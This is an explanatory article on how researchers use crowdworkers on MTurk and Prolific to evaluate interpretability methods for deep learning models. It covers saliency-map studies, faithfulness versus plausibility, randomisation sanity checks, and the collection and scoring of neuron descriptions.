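# Using crowdsourcing to interpret deep learning models

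## What crowdsourced studies of deep learning models are

A deep learning model is a program that learns its task from examples. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program's outputs mostly match the right answers. Nobody chooses those numbers by hand, and reading them gives little idea of why the model produced one output rather than another. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, build methods that turn some part of a model's workings into a form people can follow, such as a highlighted picture or a short phrase. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to put a system's workings into terms that a person can understand. By that definition, a method succeeds only if people understand what it produces, so researchers eventually have to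 test whether they do by asking them.

In crowdsourced studies of deep learning models, researchers recruit people, called crowdworkers, through an online platform and pay them to do short tasks. The researchers use their answers to describe what parts of a model respond to, to test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, or to find the model's mistakes.

### Inside an image classifier

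Suppose an image classifier, a model that assigns a label to a picture, receives a photograph of a bird on a branch and outputs "blue jay". The classifier is a neural network, made of layers of small computing elements called neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In image networks, researchers often treat a whole channel, one pattern detector applied across the entire picture, as a single neuron, and some call it a unit. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

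A neuron in the middle of an image network may activate strongly on pictures with blue feathers and weakly on others. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run thousands of photographs through the network and collect the ones that activate the neuron most. If most of them show blue birds, "blue feathers" is a reasonable first guess.

Often the collection is a jumble, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also speak of features. A feature is a pattern that the network represents, carried by one neuron or by a direction across many, that is, by a particular combination of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split another network's activations into many features, few of them active at once. If h is the list of activations for one input, the autoencoder approximates it (leaving aside a constant term) as

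h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the same for every input, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on this input. Training pushes the sum towards h while keeping most of the strengths at zero.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* describes an autoencoder of this kind with 24,576 features, 32 times the number of its input activations. The researchers started from a blue jay's blue feathers and found features that were active on similar colouring across the dataset. When they turned down the "blue feathers" feature on a blue jay photograph, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey bird of the same family. This intervention is better evidence than a gallery of similar pictures because it ties the feature to the classifier's output, although a single photograph is little evidence of how regular the effect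 is. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied the technique to an aircraft classifier, blurring parts of the image and suppressing features. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures, but some mixed unrelated patterns, and the features could be located only coarsely in the image. With sparse autoencoders, somebody still has to look at the pictures that activate a feature and say what they have in common.

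A saliency map, another kind of explanation, is an image overlay marking the regions that an explanation method identifies as important to the model's output. One simple method measures how much the "blue jay" score changes when each pixel changes slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. A researcher may find the classification sensible if the colour is concentrated on the wing, or suspect that the classifier relies on the background if it is concentrated on the branch. Either conclusion could be wrong, because an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it seems to people) is separate from its faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the model computes).

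### How a study runs on a platform

Many crowd studies of deep networks ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks that opened in 2005. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Other researchers use Prolific, an online platform that recruits participants for studies.

On MTurk, the researcher, called a "requester", first split the work into tasks that a person could finish in a web browser. In Amazon's example, a project to categorise 10,000 images became 10,000 tasks, which hundreds of workers could do at the same time. The requester set the reward for each task and the number of different workers who should answer it. Qualifications limited who could take part, for instance by location or past performance. Requesters could first post the task in a "sandbox", a copy of the marketplace where no money changed hands,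 and many tested the page there by completing their own tasks.

Workers then browsed the list, previewed a task, and accepted it or moved on. Amazon warned requesters that workers would skip a task if the reward looked too small for the effort. After a worker submitted an answer, the requester approved or rejected it, and approval released the payment. If the requester did neither, MTurk approved the answer automatically after a set time, so approval did not guarantee that anyone had read the answer.

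Researchers therefore add checks of their own. They can give the same photograph to several workers and compare the answers. They can also look for inattentive participants with catch trials, which are questions with obvious answers, such as whether a picture of a bicycle shows a bird. Some wrong answers still get through, and researchers call these label noise.

### What the workers do

Crowdworkers do three different jobs in this research, and their answers mean different things in each.

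Annotators label data that researchers use to test claims about the model. For example, to test the claim that a certain neuron responds to blue feathers, workers look at photographs and mark whether each one shows blue feathers. They don't need to know that a neural network is involved. The researchers then correlate these labels with the neuron's activations on the same photographs. A strong correlation supports the description, and a correlation near zero counts against it. *Beyond Top Activations (2025)* reports a small study of this design on MTurk, covering five neurons in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The candidate descriptions were categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so the researchers could also check the workers' answers, and they found an error rate of roughly 13%. Random errors at that rate weaken the correlation and make a good description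 look worse than it is.

When a study measures a crowdworker's own understanding, the crowdworker is called a participant. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution (2017)*, 50 people on MTurk looked at saliency maps for captioned pictures and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. By the researchers' approximate ground truth, the picture mattered much more in every case, but the participants were right only 52% of the time. Questions like this are often put as a forced choice, in which a person must pick one of a fixed set of answers, so that guessing has a known success rate. That rate is usually the chance level, the score a participant would get without the understanding the test is meant to measure. With two options it is 50%, so these participants had learned almost nothing about the question from the maps. The score doesn't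 show whether the maps were inaccurate or the participants misread accurate ones.

Investigators look for a model's faults. An investigator given the bird classifier might try images of blue jays in snow, in flight or half hidden by leaves, and note which ones it mislabels. In *What Can Crowd Computing Do for the Next Generation of AI Systems?*, Gadiraju and Yang describe using crowds to detect "unknown unknowns", errors that they trace to concepts missing from the model or underrepresented in it. Crowds have also supplied new examples for retraining the model. Gadiraju and Yang consider this example-by-example approach too limited, because one missing concept can appear in any number of images, and they would rather have workers name the concept.

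Researchers sometimes give people saliency maps to help with the search. *How explainable AI affects human performance (2024)*, a systematic review, lists studies with mixed results. The maps helped people notice that a classifier relied on an irrelevant cue, but only under some conditions. One study found that they could also lead to confirmation bias.

An annotator's answer describes a photograph, and it becomes evidence about the model only when researchers compare it with an activation. A participant's answer is evidence of how well that participant understands an explanation. An investigator makes a claim about the model directly, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the same input again. Gadiraju and Yang distinguish only two groups: people who do computational work for AI systems, which includes annotators and investigators, and people whose interaction with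 those systems is being studied, which includes participants.

### Real users, lay people, or nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim start from a rule that holds elsewhere in machine learning, that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. They classify evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and what the task is. These categories are still used, for example in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data (2026)*.

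Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation method with real users doing the real task. If the method is meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, researchers have doctors use it to make diagnoses and measure whether their diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim's baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help with the same task. This is the most direct of the three tests, and it takes the most time and effort.

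Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler experiments that keep the essence of the application. Lay people can do them, so the pool of subjects is larger and the researcher doesn't have to pay trained experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several designs. In one, people choose the better of two explanations, but their choice can't be scored against the model and mainly measures how plausible they find the explanations. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on an input, usually with an explanation available. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. If the classifier labels a bluebird "blue jay", for example, the correct prediction is "blue jay". *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks (2020)* found that people predicted a classifier's output significantly more accurately with saliency maps than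 without, but even with the maps they were right only 60.7% of the time. In counterfactual simulation, a person says what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property of an explanation, such as how few features it uses, as a proxy for its quality, with no human experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly for kinds of models that earlier experiments with people have already validated, and allow it where a method is immature or a human experiment would be unethical. A newer proxy is the vision-language model, which processes images and text together. It can replace human annotators by scoring how well a phrase such as "blue feathers" fits each photograph.

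Crowd studies with participants are mostly human-grounded, but this depends on the application. A crowdworker may be much like the intended user of a phone app that identifies birds for casual birdwatchers, but is a poor substitute for a radiologist when the classifier reads X-rays. Annotation doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because people supply labels for a formal score and receive no explanations. It is closest to functionally-grounded evaluation, but it uses human data. Investigators look for errors, a real task that engineers or auditors would normally do. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open how far success on a simplified task carries over to the real one, and asked what a simpler task must preserve.

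### Why crowds, and how often anyone asks people

Researchers used crowds because they needed many judgements, quickly, from people who had not built the method. A network has thousands of neurons or features to describe, and each description must be checked on many images. Gadiraju and Yang add that crowds make large behavioural experiments and randomised trials possible. Independence matters as much as volume, because the inventor of a saliency method knows what its maps ought to show and is badly placed to judge whether a stranger could read them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that many of the human evaluations they reviewed did not disclose how the subjects were related to the authors, so readers cannot tell whether the subjects had a motive to call the technique good.

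Most papers on explainable AI report no test with people, though estimates of the share that do vary widely. Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract with terms suggesting human evaluation, and 128 of those had tested their method with people, or 0.7% of the total. That figure is best read as a minimum, because the search excluded workshop papers and missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study". It looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback", but not "study". Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated with users.

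In a newer count, *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer fixed yes-or-no questions about the claims in 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine learning conferences. About 11% of the papers claimed a user study, while 56% claimed an experiment on faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but the check was too small to show how often the model miscounted user studies. They left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. For papers at machine learning conferences, between one in ten and one in five is a fairer estimate than Suh and colleagues' headline figure.

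Neither team counted crowdworkers separately from students, colleagues or doctors. Tests with people can also be weak. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many of the 128, the evaluation amounted to asking people a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable, or asking which of two explanations was better when one was plainly defective.

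## Deciding what workers' answers can show about a model

Suppose 80 of 100 crowdworkers say that a saliency map explains well why a classifier labeled a photograph "blue jay". They may have said so because the map shows how the classifier works, because they liked its neat outline, or because it highlights a wing and they know that blue jays have blue wings. The count alone doesn't show why they chose that answer. Researchers have to decide which claim they want to make before they recruit anyone, because the claim determines what they must measure besides the workers' answers.

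### From an answer to a claim

When an annotator ticks "contains blue feathers" for a photograph, several things must hold before the tick is evidence about a neuron.

The worker must have looked at the photograph and answered honestly, so the inference fails if they clicked carelessly or pasted the question into a language model. They must also have understood the question as the researcher meant it. Someone who ticks the box for a blue-grey pigeon, for example, is labelling a broader concept than the one being tested.

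The researcher then has to compare the answer with something measured in the model, here the neuron's activation. Studies that only collect ratings of how reasonable an explanation looks lack this comparison, so their ratings aren't evidence for or against a claim about the model.

The study must also measure what the claim is about. A high activation shows that the neuron responded to the photograph, but not that the classifier used this response to choose the label. Testing that requires an intervention, such as turning down the "blue feathers" feature and checking whether the label changes. The result must also hold for the photographs, people and task in the claim, which may differ from those in the study.

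Collecting more answers reduces the effect of careless clicks, because random errors average out. But it doesn't help if the study never compares the answers with the model, so ten thousand ratings of how reasonable a map looks are no better evidence about the classifier than ten.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computed. Later papers often cite this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce sentences people find convincing, but those sentences may not match what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction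 that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (2020) concludes that researchers should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality to evaluate its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. People can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They may even rate a faithful explanation badly. If a classifier labels a bird "blue jay" because of the branch it sits on, a faithful heat map highlights the branch, and workers who recognise the bird by its feathers will probably give the map a low rating.

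The rule still allows some human input. Annotators judge photographs rather than explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation as an existing test of faithfulness. Forward simulation compares people's predictions of the model's output with the actual output.

They are more wary of studies that measure how well people perform a task with a model's help. In their invented example, a heat map over a text highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users accept the model's answer when the map looks sensible, reject it when the map looks odd, and so make better decisions. The map indicates whether the answer is correct, but not which words influenced it, even though it appears to show this.

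Measuring faithfulness without people is hard too, because researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly and have to use proxies. One common proxy is erasure, which means removing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different proxies rely on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the finding that existing criteria rank explanations differently. Researchers who call an explanation faithful should therefore say how they measured it. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic can always find an input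 where it fails.

### Convincing maps that hardly depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The reasoning is easiest to see in a model with two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The learned weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly the output reacts to each input, and a gradient-based explanation consists of these two numbers. Replacing the weights with random values must therefore change the explanation, and an explanation that stayed the same could not have been describing the weights.

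In their parameter-randomisation test, the researchers replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the saliency maps and measured their similarity to the originals. The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change however many layers the researchers randomised.

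In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps. This helps to explain why the maps look convincing, because the outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for the label "bird". With two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which against it. However, the shape of a junco, a small songbird, remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

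Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with similarity measures, without asking crowdworkers. Still, workers would presumably rate guided-backpropagation maps from a random network about the same as those from a trained one, because the maps look nearly the same. A researcher using ratings can check for this by including maps from a randomised network. If those maps are rated as highly as the trained network's, the ratings don't depend on anything the network learned.

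Passing the test proves less than failing it seems to. A review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), calls sensitivity to the parameters a necessary condition for a correct explanation, but not a sufficient one. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets excellent marks. One of the similarity measures contains the factor

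(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor almost vanishes and the method appears highly sensitive to the model.

Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should change only partly when the upper layers are randomized and the lower layers keep their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to the water behind a fish, random layers above them can't make the water affect the output. When they instead tested methods by covering patches of the image and measuring the change in output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than three gradient-based methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation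 passes the test on images built so that only one of several objects determines the label.

These objections are good reasons not to rank saliency methods by the randomisation tests, or to reject a method only because it fails them. But they do little to justify relying on plausibility ratings. The guided-backpropagation maps still looked like reasonable explanations when every layer was random, and the argument about trained lower layers doesn't apply in that case.

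The same check has since exposed a weakness in scores that do use measurements from the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to pick out the words that activated the feature. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The descriptions for the random copies could be accurate, since a feature in a random network may be active on one particular word, but they described nothing the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) held parts of the autoencoder itself at random values and got an interpretability score of 0.87, against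 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A good match with activations therefore supports the claim that a description fits a feature, but researchers also need a random baseline to claim that the model learned the feature.

### Confidence and agreement

Researchers who can't score workers' answers against the model sometimes use the workers' confidence or agreement instead. In two studies where the right answers were available, neither was a good indicator of correctness.

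The MTurk experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* also recorded the confidence of its participants, who did little better than chance. The researchers had trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. For some networks the caption always named the object, and for others a random word often replaced it. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. If it was still accurate, it had been using the picture rather than the caption.

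Each participant did six tasks. In each task, they saw four images with their saliency maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale. Participants were about as likely to mark "very confident" when they were wrong as when they were right. For images of cabs, participants who saw maps from a network trained with accurate captions wrongly thought the caption mattered more than the picture. Whenever one of the two saliency methods led people to the right answer, the other did not.

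The study was small, with about 25 people per network if the researchers split them evenly. The 50% chance level is also approximate, because participants rated both the picture and the caption and could give them the same rating. Still, the study found no link between confidence and correctness, which is a reason to be wary of any study that collects only confidence. The same caution may apply to studies of a network's features, which can seem clearer to people than they are.

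Agreement among workers was no better a guide to the model in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025). Some language models write out steps before giving an answer, and people tend to read these steps as a record of how the model got there. The researchers removed one step at a time from solutions to school mathematics problems and had the model regenerate a later step. If the later step's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one. They then asked 80 participants on Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree, which of four earlier steps a given step depended on.

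In one question, the step to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The step that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," but most readers would probably pick the earlier step that restates the problem and mentions the 60 meters.

Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. That average combines their scores on text from the study's two models, which were 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, below chance, for Qwen-3. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, far more agreement than chance would produce. The popular answer was correct on only 10 of those 25 questions (40%), where guessing would have got about six. People who share a language and schooling can misread a text in the same way, so researchers who rely on a majority vote can mistake a shared error for a finding.

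### Simplified tasks and real decisions

Scoring people's predictions against a model's output avoids these problems, but it doesn't show whether the result holds outside the test. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two MTurk experiments with nearly the same materials. Both used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The researchers made the AI wrong on a quarter of the plates. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of plates it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

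In the first experiment, 183 participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Example photographs (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with either explanation | No significant difference |
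| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | About 40% with either explanation | 63% with photographs, 48% with ingredient lists |

People preferred one explanation in the prediction experiment and the other in the decision experiment, and their trust switched too. In the decision experiment, they caught fewer of the AI's errors with the explanation they preferred. A researcher who had run only the prediction experiment would have had no reason to expect this, because people scored equally well with both explanations.

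Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause. People predicting the AI's decision have to study its explanation, but people making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. An additional study gives this some support. In it, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, and eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction experiment.

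The researchers repeated both online experiments with almost identical set-ups and got the same main results. But the decision task was a ten-minute job on MTurk in which mistakes had no consequences, so the gap between a simplified test and work in a hospital, for example, could be larger or different. Because the AI was simulated, the experiments also couldn't address faithfulness. They do show that preference and trust are poor substitutes for measured performance. Trust can be easy to raise. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* cites an experiment in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the researchers had picked the words at random.

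### When people's judgement is the thing to measure

Researchers who want to know what a model computes are often better off measuring the model directly than asking crowdworkers. But many researchers want to know whether people can understand a model, which is what interpretability means on Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. In that case, people's understanding of an explanation is itself what the researcher wants to measure, rather than a proxy for something inside the network. Jacovi and Goldberg, who are strict about faithfulness, accept usefulness to people as a separate goal that user studies can measure.

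Measurements inside the model can also miss a complete failure to explain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one network turns activations into text and another reconstructs the activations from that text. In principle, training could produce a private code, with strings that allow accurate reconstruction but mean nothing to a reader. Anyone who read the text would notice this failure, which reconstruction accuracy alone would not reveal.

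The reply depends on asking the right people. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, defended their use of MTurk workers by arguing that the workers represent general users, who need not know anything about neural networks. That defence doesn't apply to tools meant for experts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise points out that plausibility depends on the judge's expertise and background.

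Workers' answers show whether they understand a model only if the study tests their understanding instead of asking them to rate it. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment, participants said they understood the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, although they caught its errors much more often with one of them. A person can also understand an explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the model, if the explanation is inaccurate. To show that people understand the model itself, researchers have to give them a task with a correct answer, such as predicting the model's output or finding a fault that the researchers planted in it.

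### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People like it | Ratings or choices from the intended users, made during the task they would use it for, with a serious alternative to compare | People may prefer the explanation with which they perform worse |
| People agree on it | Independent answers from several people, with more agreement than chance would produce | People may share the same misreading |
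| People can predict with it | Predictions on new inputs, scored against the model's actual outputs and compared with chance and with a group that saw no explanation | Success may not carry over to real decisions, and the explanation may help for reasons other than the one it appears to give |
| It describes the model | A match with activations across many inputs, or a predicted change in the output after an intervention; for claims about what the model learned, also a comparison with a randomised network | Different measures of faithfulness may disagree, and a description may fit an activation that has no effect on the output |

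## Collecting and scoring descriptions of what a neuron responds to

Crowdworkers have both proposed and tested descriptions of what a neuron responds to, such as "blue feathers." In early studies, they looked at the images that activated a neuron most and wrote down what those images had in common. Software can now write the descriptions, leaving workers to check them. The usual check is easy to run, but some descriptions that are plainly wrong get a perfect score.

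### Naming the common theme

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examined what the inner layers of a scene classifier had learned. It compared two networks with the same architecture. One was trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and the other to sort 1.3 million photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 object categories. The scene network was trained without object labels, so any unit that responded to beds must have learned to do so as the network learned to recognise bedrooms.

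A photograph of a bedroom shows many things besides a bed, so the researchers first located the part of each image that excited the unit. They made about 5,000 copies of the image, each with a small patch covering a different spot, and ran them through the network. They then mapped how much covering each spot changed the activation, with large changes marking the spots that mattered. By averaging these maps over a unit's top images, they estimated the size and shape of the region it responds to, then cropped the images to such regions.

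Workers on MTurk saw the 60 cut-down images that activated one unit most strongly. They named the common theme in their own words, for example "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the images that did not fit it. They also assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. The researchers offered no list of terms, because a list could have kept them from finding properties they had not thought of. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker could submit the task only after marking all three as misfits.

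Zhou and colleagues scored each unit by the share of its images that fitted the theme, which they called the unit's precision. A unit with 50 lamps among its 60 images would score 83%. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, and the researchers counted only these when they compared layers. Units in the early layers responded more often to colours and simple elements, and units in the later layers to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on objects.

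The same worker named the theme and decided which images fitted it, so a vaguer name could earn a higher score. For example, an image of a candle fits "light source" but not "lamp". To check the workers' names, the researchers ran the scene network on 8,220 photographs from the SUN database, in which people had already labelled every object. Many units in the last convolutional layer picked out the object that the workers had named. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 did not detect objects.

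### Sixty thousand descriptions

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected names on a much larger scale, having MTurk workers describe about 20,000 units from seven vision networks, including classifiers, image generators and a network trained without labels. Each worker saw the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence about what those regions showed. Three workers described each unit, which produced 60,000 descriptions. Workers earned 8 cents per description, or about $4,800 in total.

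The researchers wanted the descriptions as training data. They used them to build MILAN, a system that describes units in networks no worker has looked at. Among its candidate descriptions, MILAN selects the d that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the unit's set of top images, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those images as d, p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all, and λ is a weight, which the researchers set to 0.2. The second term counts against stock phrases that fit almost everything.

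The three workers who described a unit often wrote quite different things. Hernandez and colleagues measured their agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. The average agreement was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. Workers may have described the same feature in different ways, so low agreement does not necessarily mean that they were careless. For one unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the three descriptions were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", which may all refer to the same whiskers.

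Such disagreement is a problem when researchers treat the workers' descriptions as correct answers. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) used 103 units for which at least two of the three workers had written similar descriptions. They scored three automatic methods, including MILAN, by how closely each method's descriptions resembled the workers'. They then gave every unit the same one-word description, "depictions", and it had a better overall average than any of the methods on all three measures of text similarity.

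Bai and colleagues blame noise and disagreement among the workers, and they advise against using the dataset as ground truth. The similarity measures are probably also partly to blame, since they compare only texts and don't use the images. A bland word is moderately close to every sentence, while a precise description is close only to sentences that use the same words. MILAN's descriptions were blander than the workers' descriptions it was trained on. They used about 1,000 different words, compared with the workers' 4,600, and were little more than half as long.

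We can't tell from the workers' sentences, or from how much the workers agree, which of two descriptions fits a neuron better. The dataset still records what people see in these images, and free-text answers have other uses, as a study with Prolific participants in the next section shows.

### Rating a description against the top images

Most researchers have therefore shown workers a finished description beside the neuron's top images and asked whether the two match. Bai and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on their method, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). In DnD, one model captions a neuron's top images, and a language model condenses the captions into a few candidate descriptions. An image generator then produces images of each candidate, and DnD chooses among the candidates partly by how strongly their images activate the neuron.

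The researchers compared DnD with MILAN and with two methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts. Network Dissection compares the image regions where a neuron is active with people's pixel-by-pixel labels for each concept. CLIP-Dissect needs no such labels because it uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to estimate how well each concept fits each image.

Each worker saw the ten images that most activated a neuron, then four descriptions, one from each method. The worker rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each description accurately described most of the ten images, then picked the best of the four. Three workers evaluated each of 1,000 neurons, 800 from ResNet-50 and 200 from the smaller ResNet-18, for a total of 3,000 responses.

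The researchers discarded a response as inconsistent if the description the worker picked as best was not among those the worker had rated highest. This removed roughly a quarter of the data, leaving 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18. The check is also lenient. Someone who clicked at random would pass it 36% of the time, and someone who gave all four descriptions the same rating would always pass.

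In the responses that remained, DnD did best. On ResNet-50 its descriptions had an average rating of 4.15, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection, and workers picked its description as the best 51% of the time. The results for ResNet-18 were similar.

The researchers note that the results may depend on which ten images the workers see. They ranked images by a neuron's average activation across the image, as CLIP-Dissect does. Ranking by the highest activation anywhere in the image would probably have suited MILAN better, and they found no way of ranking them that would be fair to every method.

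### What ten images leave out

A larger problem would remain even with attentive workers and a fair choice of ten images, because a description can score well while missing most of the images that activate a neuron. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, and 20 of those dogs are terriers. A neuron fires on every dog and on nothing else, but most strongly on terriers, so its ten top images all show terriers. Workers who see these images next to the description "terrier" will give it full marks, even though 80 of the 100 photographs that activate the neuron show other dogs.

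"Animal" and the correct description, "dog", would also get full marks. The table compares the three descriptions, and its last three columns treat the neuron as either on or off.

| Description | Fits the top ten images | Share of active images that show it (recall) | Share of images showing it that are active (precision) | Correlation with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 10 of 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
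| Dog | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

If a neuron responds to dogs, the description "terrier" is too specific. Workers would notice this if they also saw images that activate the neuron more weakly, because these would include labradors and poodles. The description "animal" is too generic, but workers can't discover this from images that activate the neuron, since every dog is an animal. They have to look at images that don't activate it and find cats and horses among them.

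Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put this in general terms. They treat a description as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. The rating test then estimates

recall = (active images that show the concept) / (active images)

and it estimates this only for the handful of images that count as active because they are at the very top. Zhou and colleagues called the same fraction precision because they thought of it the other way round, with the unit as a lamp detector whose detections could be right or wrong. Under either name, the fraction contains nothing about images outside the top set.

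Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores can be used to detect bad descriptions by taking neurons with a known best concept and corrupting that concept's labels. In one test, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. In the other, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding new ones at random, which imitates a description that is too generic. A good score should fall in both cases. On real neurons from vision and language models, recall fell for 99% of neurons when labels were missing, but for none when there were extra labels. Precision fell for all but a few neurons when there were extra labels, but for only 46% when labels were missing. Correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons in both tests.

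The researchers tried 18 scores, five of which passed both tests. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient, so they also compared the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, where each neuron stands for one label. Correlation was the best score at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, and recall was among the worse ones.

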